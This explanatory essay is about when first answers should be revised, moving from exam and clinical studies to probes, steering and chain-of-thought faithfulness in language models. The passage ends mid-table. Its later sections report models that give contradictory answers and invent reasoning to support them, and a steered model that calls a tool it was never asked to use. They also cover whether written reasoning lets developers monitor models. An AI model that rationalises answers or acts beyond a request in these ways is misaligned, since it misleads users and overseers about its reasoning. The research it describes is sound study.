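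Deciding whether to revise an answer by how sure one felt when giving it works better than always keeping or always changing it. According to The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, both kept and revised answers in college exams could be right more often than wrong, and only the confidence students recorded at the time indicated which to revise. In the two-response experiments, people were highly confident in their wrong answers, but those questions were designed to make a wrong answer feel right. Doubt is more informative on an ordinary exam, where students often feel unsure because they don't know the material.

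Long reconsideration is not a good sign either. Procop and colleagues describe a study of medical students by Crabtree, Thompson and Robertson (2024). The students spent an average of 45 seconds on questions where they made a single change from wrong to right, slightly less than on questions where they made no change. They spent just over two minutes on questions where they made a single change from right to wrong. This doesn't show that the extra time caused the mistakes, because students spend longer on questions they find hard. But it suggests that many useful corrections come from noticing a slip or suddenly remembering a fact, which takes very little deliberation.

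### When experts answer at once

The people in these studies were mostly students or members of the public, answering questions outside their expertise. The strongest case for trusting a first answer comes from people who have spent years on the same kind of problem. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. Most of the commanders had considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would recognise a familiar kind of fire, think of an action that suited it, and imagine carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and if they couldn't fix the problem, they moved on to the next idea. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. It includes some deliberation, but the commander uses it to test one answer instead of choosing among several.

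*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) tested 85 young handball players. The players watched a video of an attack until it froze, and immediately said what the player with the ball should do. They then listed every other option they could think of and chose the best. Professional coaches rated all the options. The players' immediate choices were better on average than the ones they settled on after making a list. Options tended to get worse as the list went on, so a longer list mainly gave players more chances to replace a good answer with a worse one.

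Interviews with successful commanders cannot show how often recognition fails, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting failures of expert intuition. He and Klein tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that people can develop intuitions worth trusting if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and if they have had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighting and chess meet both conditions, while picking individual stocks and making long-range political forecasts do not. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the conditions hold, because people feel just as sure of intuitions they have learned from noise.

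### Doctors who settle on a diagnosis early

Some medical specialties meet these conditions better than others. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasts anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who rarely find out what they missed. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether doctors should distrust their first diagnosis.

The case for distrusting first answers rests largely on reviews of past errors. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of wrong, late or missed diagnosis and found cognitive mistakes in 74 of them. The most common was premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was a much rarer cause. If this is right, many of the doctors could have avoided the error by thinking for longer.

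In experiments, making doctors think for longer has done little to improve their diagnoses. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, gave 204 Canadian trainee doctors 20 written cases. They told one year's volunteers to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and the next year's to be careful and thorough. The quick group spent 69 seconds on each case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group spent 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. Both groups took longer over the cases they got wrong, much as the medical students did in their exam. The trainees were not randomly assigned, so a difference between the two years could have hidden a benefit from slowing down, but only if it cancelled out that benefit almost exactly.

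Hindsight may explain much of the disagreement. Reviews like Graber's include only errors, so they cannot show how often doctors stop early and are right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, doctors accept the first plausible diagnosis for 900 and are wrong 5% of the time, making 45 errors. They keep looking in the other 100 cases, which are harder, and are wrong 10% of the time, making ten more. Reviewers who saw only the 55 errors would attribute 82% of them to premature closure, even though the doctors were right more often when they stopped early.

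Reviewers also know how each case turned out. In *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked doctors with an interest in diagnostic error to look for cognitive biases in written accounts of how a colleague had reached a diagnosis. Each account had two versions, identical except for an ending that implied the diagnosis was either right or wrong. The doctors found about twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis, and they disagreed widely about which biases were present. Calling a decision "premature" may therefore add little to saying that it was wrong.

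The experiments are also limited because Norman's trainees had all the findings in front of them, so extra time let them reread the case but gave them no new information. In a clinic, a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may also fail to ask another question or order another test. Premature closure could therefore do harm even if twenty more seconds with a written case make no difference.

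What doctors do with the extra time also matters. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents*, Mamede and colleagues (2010) had trainees assess cases of certain diseases, then gave them new cases that looked similar but had different causes. Second-year trainees often gave the diagnosis they had just seen. They did better when they went back and listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, which made them look for evidence that their first answer could not explain. Staal and colleagues (2022) pooled trials of checklists and other reasoning aids for doctors and found a small average improvement in accuracy, but results varied widely between trials.

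## What people do with evidence after they have chosen

More thought can improve a first answer only if the person still gives new evidence its proper weight. Psychologists test whether people do this by controlling exactly what someone sees before and after choosing. This is easiest with simple judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. In these tasks, people both correct themselves very quickly and discount evidence that contradicts their choice.

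### Changing course in mid-movement

In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) had three people watch flickering dots, some of which drifted left or right. They answered by moving a handle to a target on one side, and the dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials, they started towards one target and then curved round to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, and all three were more accurate at the end of their movements than at the start.

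Participants saw nothing new after they began to move, but they had not yet used everything they had seen. The team estimated that signals take 300 to 400 milliseconds in total to travel from the eye to the decision and then to the hand, so dots shown in the last third of a second before the movement came too late to affect its first direction. Random fluctuations in the dots supported this explanation. Early fluctuations helped predict the hand's first direction, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds hardly did. When people changed their minds, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final answer, which would be unlikely if people were only correcting a slip of the hand or rethinking what they had seen earlier.

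Resulaj and colleagues extended the drift-diffusion model to cover these reversals. The first movement depends on whether the total evidence reaches +B or −B first, but evidence keeps accumulating as the late signals arrive. The answer changes only if the total moves back by a set amount, ΔB, before a deadline. For all three people, ΔB was between B and 2B, so they switched only when the total favoured the other answer, but they needed less evidence for it than they had needed for the first.

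Changing an answer in response to clues that arrive after it can raise accuracy. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, and someone answers once one option leads by two clues. That answer is right 84.5% of the time. If three more clues were already on their way, the person switches only when all three favor the other option, which puts it one ahead. This happens on 7.6% of questions. Switching corrects an error on 5.3% of questions and spoils a right answer on 2.3%, so accuracy rises to 87.5%.

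The first movement was therefore an answer but not yet a commitment, because late evidence could still reverse it. Acting early makes sense when time is short and corrections are easy. When two participants slowed down, their first movements were more accurate and they changed their minds less. Someone who answers with a quick eye movement can't redirect it after changing their mind.

The basic finding has held up in other small experiments. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) had 14 people choose between two or four possible directions, and changes of mind improved accuracy in both versions. But late signals can't explain every reversal, because Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* that people also changed their minds when no further evidence was available after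 the first decision, mostly when their first response had been slow.

### How choosing changes the weight of evidence

These corrections used evidence that had arrived before the person moved. When new evidence arrives after a choice, people tend to give it too little weight. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman and colleagues, 2015), people saw eight two-digit numbers and judged whether their average was above or below 50. They then saw eight more and estimated the average of all 16. On other trials, they pressed the space bar at the halfway point instead of choosing. Choosing made their estimates worse, and in a second experiment, with visual evidence, it made people less likely to revise a decision. The team's modelling suggested that choosing reduced the effect of later evidence in proportion to the strength of that evidence, which explained the results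 better than a fixed bias towards the chosen answer.

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, asked whether people discount all later evidence or mainly the evidence that contradicts them. Ten people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then watched a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. The team modelled each estimate as

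estimate = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ are the two directions as the person perceived them, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the person gave them. The second cloud received more weight when it agreed with the person's choice than when it contradicted it. To see what this does, suppose the first cloud always has a weight of 0.5, and the second has 0.5 if it agrees but 0.3 if it doesn't. Someone who sees 10° clockwise and then 10° anticlockwise will estimate 2° clockwise, although the true average is zero.

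The bias followed people's choices more closely than what they had seen, so someone who mistook the first cloud for clockwise went on to favour clockwise evidence. Talluri and colleagues also considered a model in which a temporary tendency towards one direction distorted both judgements and the choice had no effect, but it fitted worse for nine of the ten people. The sample was small, and the team had excluded four other people whose estimates followed the dots too loosely. But the same pattern appeared in data from 21 people who had done the number task, which does not involve judging motion.

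*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) later used both teams' data to compare trials with a choice halfway through against trials with a plain button press. People gave more weight to the second half of the evidence after a button press, but more to the first half after a choice. The two weights added up to about the same total either way, so choosing seems to have moved weight from later to earlier evidence. People didn't learn whether they had to choose until the first half was over, so they can't have watched it more carefully in preparation. Those who discounted later evidence most after choosing also showed the strongest preference for evidence that agreed with their choice.

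Overall, people's estimates rose and fell with the true average about as steeply whether or not they had made a choice. The slopes differed by only 0.03 in the dots task and 0.01 in the number task. This is compatible with Bronfman's finding that choosing made estimates worse, because the slope depends mostly on the sum of the weights people give to the two halves of the evidence. Someone who gives the halves weights of 0.7 and 0.3 will have about the same slope as someone who gives each 0.5, but will make larger errors whenever the halves differ.

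### Confidence and contrary evidence

The bias is stronger when people feel sure. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people a cloud of moving dots, asked for its direction and a confidence rating, then showed a second cloud before asking again. To change confidence without changing accuracy, they increased the share of dots moving the wrong way from 5% to 15% and added enough dots moving the right way to compensate. Accuracy stayed the same, but average confidence rose by 2.4 percentage points. The more this raised someone's confidence, the more it reduced their changes of mind, with a correlation of −0.69 among 28 people. The average rise was small, and a few people became less confident, so this evidence rests mainly on differences between people. The team found the same relationship in two further groups.

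A confident person might reasonably keep their answer because the first cloud gave them strong evidence, which they are still counting. In the drift-diffusion model, this would put the starting point for the second decision closer to the threshold for the first answer. Bias would instead change the drift, so that a second cloud of the same strength had less effect if it contradicted the first answer. Rollwage and colleagues found both effects, and the one on drift was larger. They then recorded 25 people's brain activity and trained a classifier to predict from it whether a person was deciding on left or right. After a confident choice, the decoded signal moved readily towards the second cloud's direction if that direction agreed with the choice, but barely moved if it didn't.

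The second cloud always moved in the true direction, so ignoring it could only do harm. People therefore saw contrary evidence only after making a mistake, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of whatever caused the mistake. The 2018 experiment avoids this problem because the direction of its second cloud didn't depend on the first. A later paper, *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, also reports two experiments in which higher confidence in a first choice went with more biased use of later evidence.

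When people can choose what to look at, they look more at what they have already picked. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two patches held more dots. After answering, people had four seconds to switch between the patches as they liked, then answered again. They spent longer on the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident, although viewing both equally would have been the best way to compare them. Those who favoured their chosen patch most were least likely to change their minds. Their second answers were still more accurate than their first.

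Looking longer at the patch they chose may not itself keep people from correcting their mistakes. In a second experiment, the team sometimes fixed the viewing times, often showing one patch for three times as long as the other. When they did, viewing time was no longer linked to changes of mind. Kaanders and colleagues infer that it matters whether people gather the evidence themselves. Another possibility is that people look longer at an answer because they have already decided to keep it. The chosen patch also stayed highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes to it.

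None of this shows whether people fail to register contrary evidence or register it but make less use of it. Later effort can't recover evidence that the brain barely registered. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people who saw 12 small discs one after another and had to estimate the centre of the region the discs came from. After six discs, people judged whether the centre was to the left or right of a line. Later discs that agreed with this judgement affected their final estimates more than discs that contradicted it. Yet activity in the parietal cortex, which helps process where things are, represented the contradicting discs precisely, so people had registered the evidence but made less use of it.

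On some trials, participants received a cue about the correct side instead of making their own judgement. They then favoured discs that agreed with the cue, but less strongly than they favoured discs that agreed with their own choices. On the trials compared, the cues were right 67% of the time and the choices only 59%, so participants were more biased towards the less reliable source.

### When ignoring contrary evidence might help

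If this bias only did harm, it would be odd for it to be so common. Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, used simulations to look for conditions in which it helps. Each simulated agent receives one piece of evidence, chooses between two answers, receives a second piece and chooses again. An unbiased agent adds up the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that its first answer is right) from the two pieces. A biased one computes

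L_final = L_first + (1 + b)L_new if the new evidence agrees with its choice, and

L_final = L_first + (1 − b)L_new if it doesn't,

where b runs from 0 to 1. At b = 1, the agent ignores all contrary evidence and so never changes its answer, which means that the second piece can't make it any more accurate. Averaged over many strengths of evidence, accuracy fell from 85% with no bias to about 77% with a strong one.

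A second kind of biased agent discounts contrary evidence more when it is more confident in its first answer. It replaces b with 2b(c − 0.5), where c is that confidence. With b = 1, an agent that is 70% sure gives contrary evidence 60% of its proper weight. It will change its answer only if the new evidence favours the other side by more than 4.1 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for an unbiased agent. An agent that is 95% sure gives contrary evidence 10% of its proper weight and will almost never change its answer.

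How well this bias works depends on whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rollwage and Fleming measured this with a ratio that equals 1 when confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the first answer alone allows. Below 1, the biased agent did worse than an unbiased one, because it often held on to wrong answers and was open to changing right ones. At 1, the two did about equally well, and above 1, the biased agent did better. The differences were about two or three percentage points.

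The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on something that the answer did not. For example, a person may press a button and immediately sense that it was the wrong one. If their confidence drops to 30%, the formula makes b negative, and contrary evidence gets 1.4 times its normal weight. Rollwage and Fleming compare this to getting a second opinion, and point out that people often notice their own errors quickly.

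The second opinion also explains why the biased agent could outperform the unbiased one. The unbiased agent used two pieces of evidence, while the biased agent's confidence gave it access to a third. An unbiased agent that combined all three correctly would do at least as well as either. The simulations therefore show that this bias can be a decent way to use a sense of having made a mistake, but they don't show that ignoring evidence is good in itself.

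The bias can also harm people who are well calibrated. With b = 1, someone who always feels 75% sure and is right 75% of the time would give contrary evidence half its proper weight, whether their first answer was right or wrong. The bias would do more harm on the trick questions in the two-response experiments, where people were often sure of wrong answers.

Lefebvre and Summerfield defend the bias on different grounds in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulations of learning by trial and error, the bias led to more accurate decisions when outcomes varied, because a run of bad luck was less likely to make the learner abandon a good option. This defence applies when contrary evidence is mostly noise, so it doesn't cover the 2020 experiment, where contrary evidence was always right.

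### Asking for an answer halfway through

A hospital might ask a doctor for a provisional diagnosis before the scan comes back, or a company might ask an interviewer for a verdict after the first of two interviews. The experiments give some reason to wait, because having to choose halfway through the evidence led people to give less weight to what came next. People who merely pressed a button at that point did not do this, although they had also seen half the evidence and may well have been leaning one way.

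The harm may be slight if the person is unsure. When two reports are equally reliable and their errors are independent, weighting them 60 to 40 instead of equally makes the typical error of the combined estimate only 2% larger, and weighting them 80 to 20 makes it 17% larger. The danger is greater when a confident early answer is followed by better evidence, such as a scan far more reliable than the examination before it. If an early answer is unavoidable, it would help to record how sure the person was and have them review the contrary findings before answering again. Park and colleagues argue that deliberate effort could counteract the bias, since the brain still represents the evidence, but showing that people can do this reliably would take a separate experiment.

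The bias found in judgements about dots may not carry over to diagnoses. The number task suggests that it isn't limited to vision, and Rollwage and Fleming cite earlier work in which people with dogmatic political views were worse at using corrective evidence about dots. Real beliefs also involve pride and reputation, which could make the bias stronger. But the experiments lasted seconds, and in the 2025 study the preference for evidence that agreed with the choice was clear only for the discs that came soon after it. This preference may fade over an hour of thought, or each new judgement may renew it.

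In most of these tasks the experimenter also supplied the evidence, whereas someone working through an argument has to think of the next consideration themselves. The patch experiment comes closest to reasoning, because people chose what to look at. Resulaj and colleagues say that their model would need additions to cover changes of mind that depend on memory or on a new way of judging the evidence, and reconsidering an argument usually involves both. The evidence that people discount contradictions after choosing is therefore fairly strong for quick judgements but only suggestive for long deliberation. Language models need to be tested directly, and researchers have run a matching experiment on them.

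## Answers a model holds before it writes any reasoning

A model that has read a question but written nothing may already lean towards an answer, but it hasn't shown a choice as people did in the moving-dots experiments by pressing a key or moving a handle. To look for this leaning, researchers train a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning starts. They then use steering, pushing the activations in the direction the probe found, to see whether the answer changes.

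### Reading an answer from the activations

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took both steps with five small models, the largest with nine billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the model's reasoning.

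For each kind of question, the team ran 500 training examples, recorded the activations at the colon, and noted whether the model eventually answered yes or no. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The result, w, is a direction that runs from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". They then scored each new question by how closely its activations x lined up with that direction:

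s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the average is (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", then w is (2, −1). A new question with activations (2.5, 1) scores 0.66, and one with activations (1, 2.2) scores −0.04. The first question has the higher score, so it is more likely to end in "yes".

Cox and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random question answered "yes" higher than a random question answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

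| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.69 to 0.88 |

Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where the probes did worst. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out those answers while reasoning. But reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes' AUC averaged 0.91, so a probe can predict a model's answer before the reasoning starts even on a task where reasoning helps.

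A low AUC is also hard to interpret. On logical deduction, the model that gained the most from reasoning (24 points) had the highest AUC, while one that gained nothing had the lowest. That model was right only 62% of the time, and answers that are close to guesses are hard to predict wherever the model computes them.

Cox and colleagues think that w represents a general concept, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", from which an observer can infer the answer. When they translated the anachronism directions into words, "impossible" was among the top results. The probe may therefore be detecting this concept rather than an answer, since a model could represent a sentence as odd without yet favouring either answer.

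### Pushing the answer the other way

To steer a model, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to its activations at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". In the two-number example, adding w once to (1, 2.2) gives (3, 1.2), which looks like a typical "yes". The team pushed a model towards the wrong answer, with increasing force, on questions it had answered correctly.

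A hard enough push in any direction will damage a model, and a damaged model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time. The team therefore also pushed the models equally far in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w always changed more answers. The difference was clearest in the larger models, because random pushes affected them less.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning often failed in one of two ways. Sometimes the model stated a false premise that supported the answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. Its reasoning still supported the original answer, which suggests that steering can change the answer without acting through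 the written reasoning.

These clean cases were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, another model classed 47 as having false premises but a valid conclusion, 40 as having true premises but an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have just made the word "yes" or "no" more likely there. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Until someone tests that, the experiment shows that the direction can influence answers, but not that a leaning at the colon normally determines them.

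### Deciding whether to use a tool

The five models had little training in long reasoning, but *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. Before the first token of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its decision or the early probe may have been wrong.

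Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. At the greatest strength they tried, the rates were:

| Model | Test | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. When steered with a different direction, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

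Steering Qwen3-4B worked better with reasoning switched on. On When2Call, it added a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning acted as a check on the first decision. But steering was applied to every token, so a long chain of thought also gave it more chances to affect the outcome.

Results differ for other reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, steering had a negligible effect, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene. With reasoning off, a probe could predict the decision from the model's activations on the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. With reasoning on, the probe did little better than text-only prediction for most of the chain of thought,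 but its AUC reached 0.976 after the reasoning ended. In that setting, the model seems to have made its decision while reasoning.

### Separating what a model prefers from what is true

A probe trained on a model that is usually right may learn to recognise the truth instead of the model's preference. The finite-answer account proposed by Zhang and colleagues avoids this, because its measure δ comes from the model's own probabilities. A model can word the same answer in several ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the accepted wordings y of each answer a:

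S(a) = log Σ P(y), and δ = S(yes) − S(no).

If two wordings of "yes" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and the only wording of "no" has 0.05, δ is log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, just above the lead of 2 required for a commitment. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the model's preference can be compared with both its eventual verdict and the truth. On questions about which of two sums was larger, the answer in the lead just before the verdict always matched the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

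The timing varied widely between tasks. When the model had to say whether four numbers had an even total, it committed after about 26 tokens and gave its verdict after about 43. The leading answer changed about four times on average before the verdict. When the model compared two sums, it committed after about five tokens, well before it could have written out the working. The early commitments were not the source of its mistakes. The eight wrong answers it committed to settled later than usual, an average of 19 tokens before the verdict, compared with 31 for the task as a whole.

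Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to predict δ. The correlation was about 0.95 when the wording of the prompt stayed the same but fell to about 0.4 on a differently worded prompt, so a developer could not safely train a probe on one prompt and rely on it for others. The strongest steering moved δ by an average of only 0.12, compared with a typical lead of 2.6, and changed no final verdicts.

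### Saying yes to a question and its reverse

Prior leanings can also show up in answers alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger, longer or later than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually said that the novel *The Great Hunt* was longer than *House of Leaves*, but also that *House of Leaves* was longer. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages for both questions, but usually put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages for one and about 600 for the other.

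The team tested 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as rationalised if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

| Model | Rationalised pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
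| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard mode | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates may reflect flaws in the questions. A human check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, which is higher than several models' rates. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, denied both that Carson City was north of Cape May County and that the county was north of the city. It compared the city with the county's northern tip in one case and with its main latitude in the other.

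Another possible explanation is that different wordings lead a model to recall different facts. The questions were deliberately about obscure books, places and people, so the models often had little to recall. In about half of the typical model's rationalised pairs, the facts changed but the argument did not, which faulty recall could explain. In 18%, the model kept its facts but changed its argument, which is harder to attribute to recall. There is also evidence that the bias precedes the reasoning. Using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B before it began reasoning, a probe explained 67% of the variation in how often the model said "yes" to different types of question. This shows a general tendency towards one answer, but not that the model had already settled on an answer to each question.

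More reasoning did not always help. With up to 1,024 tokens for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once in ten attempts, citing a lack of information. With up to 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of rationalised pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. Arcuschin and colleagues examined some of these cases and found that the model had used the longer reasoning to make up grounds for an answer.

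### How firmly models hold these answers

Even when a probe of a model's activations accurately predicts its final answer, the model may give a different answer if it has to respond without reasoning. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis and making the model answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But for the largest model on sports questions, 52% changed, although the probe's AUC was 0.96.

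*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a similar gap in addition problems. A probe could read the carries at the prompt, but the model's favoured answer kept changing during the reasoning and usually settled on the correct one only near the end. A probe can also detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that, in two model families, a probe applied just before the reasoning mentioned a possible answer recovered that answer far more accurately than the final one. In a different model and task, the final answer was easier to recover.

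A model that leans towards an answer before reasoning may still change it. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 edit correct chains of thought as lightly as possible so that they implied the opposite answer, then made each model answer from the edited version. On anachronisms, this changed 52% to 78% of answers, even though the probes were almost perfect and reasoning had barely improved accuracy. The rates were 18% to 40% on logical deduction and 16% to 54% on sports. They were lowest on social acceptability, at 10% to 18% for four of the models and 38% for the fifth. Only the early answers on social acceptability therefore came close to being commitments.

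In normal use, though, nobody supplies the opposing argument. The model writes its own reasoning, and if its initial leaning affects which facts it includes, it may never produce the argument that would have changed its answer. An answer that opposing reasoning could easily overturn may therefore last as long as one the model is firmly committed to. Similarly, people who could choose which patch of dots to look at spent longer on the one they had already picked.

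### When a model should ignore its own reasoning

A model may be right to keep its answer despite a faulty chain of thought. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist imagines an experimenter who asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and you regain control in time to choose the answer's last word. You can say "Italian", which is consistent with what you just said, or "French", which is true. Researchers who plant errors in a model's reasoning give it the same dilemma, and they count the true answer as unfaithful.

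Cox and colleagues also argue that a model that is already confident gains little from working out the answer again, and that if it makes a mistake partway through, it may do better to return to its first answer. That depends on whether its first answers or its reasoning are more reliable. Suppose a model's first answers to yes-or-no questions are right 95% of the time, its reasoning is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. When the two disagree, the first answer is right 68% of the time. The largest model's accuracy on logical deduction is 65% without reasoning and 90% with it. At those rates, the first answer would be right in only 18% of disagreements.

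Reasoning written after the answer is settled can also be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which tested models by cutting their reasoning short, makes this point about post-hoc reasoning. On an easy question, the text and the answer may both come from the same earlier computation. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which leaves out an influence, such as a planted hint, may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains of thought flagged for omitting a hint counted as faithful under other tests. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, suggests that written reasoning may still contain enough information for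 developers to monitor models.

This defence works best for questions like the one about Paris, where the model has good grounds for its first answer. It does not cover Gemini 1.5 Pro's changing page counts, because at least one answer in each contradictory pair was wrong, and the reasoning made both look well supported.

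## The point in the written reasoning where the answer stops changing

A probe applied before a model starts writing shows which answer it favors only at that moment. Forced answering can track the favored answer through the whole chain of thought, without access to the model's activations. Researchers let the model finish its reasoning, then cut off a copy of the text after the first sentence and add words that prompt an immediate answer, such as "The single, most likely answer is". They repeat this after each later sentence.

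Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. More frequent changes did not reliably improve accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the model's leaning moved more than on any set except the algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

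### Finding the last change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, turned these readings into a measure of when the answer settles. Call the answer before any reasoning A₀ and the answer after sentence i Aᵢ. The last-switch index is then

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁,

or −1 if the answer never changes. Suppose that a model writes nine sentences about a multiple-choice question and forced answering gives

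C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, B, D.

The last change is between A₈ and A₉, so t* is 8 and no text comes after it. But both appearances of B lasted for only one reading. Datta and colleagues treat such brief reversals as noise, and remove them with a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only once it has appeared k times in a row. With k = 2, the sequence becomes

C, C, C, C, C, C, D, D, D, D,

and t* falls to 5. If every sentence is 20 tokens long, 60 of the 180 tokens now come after the last change.

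Surplus can also be counted from the first time the leaning matches the final answer, which happens here after the fifth sentence and leaves 80 tokens. The same text is therefore 0%, 33% or 44% surplus, depending on the measure. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the first match and puts 41% to 52% of five models' reasoning after that point. This count includes text in which the model dropped the answer and came back to it. Smoothing can wrongly erase a correction made in the very last sentence, because the new answer appears only once.

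Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures are averages over very different tasks, as the smoothed results show.

| Task | Answer changed | Tokens after last change | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
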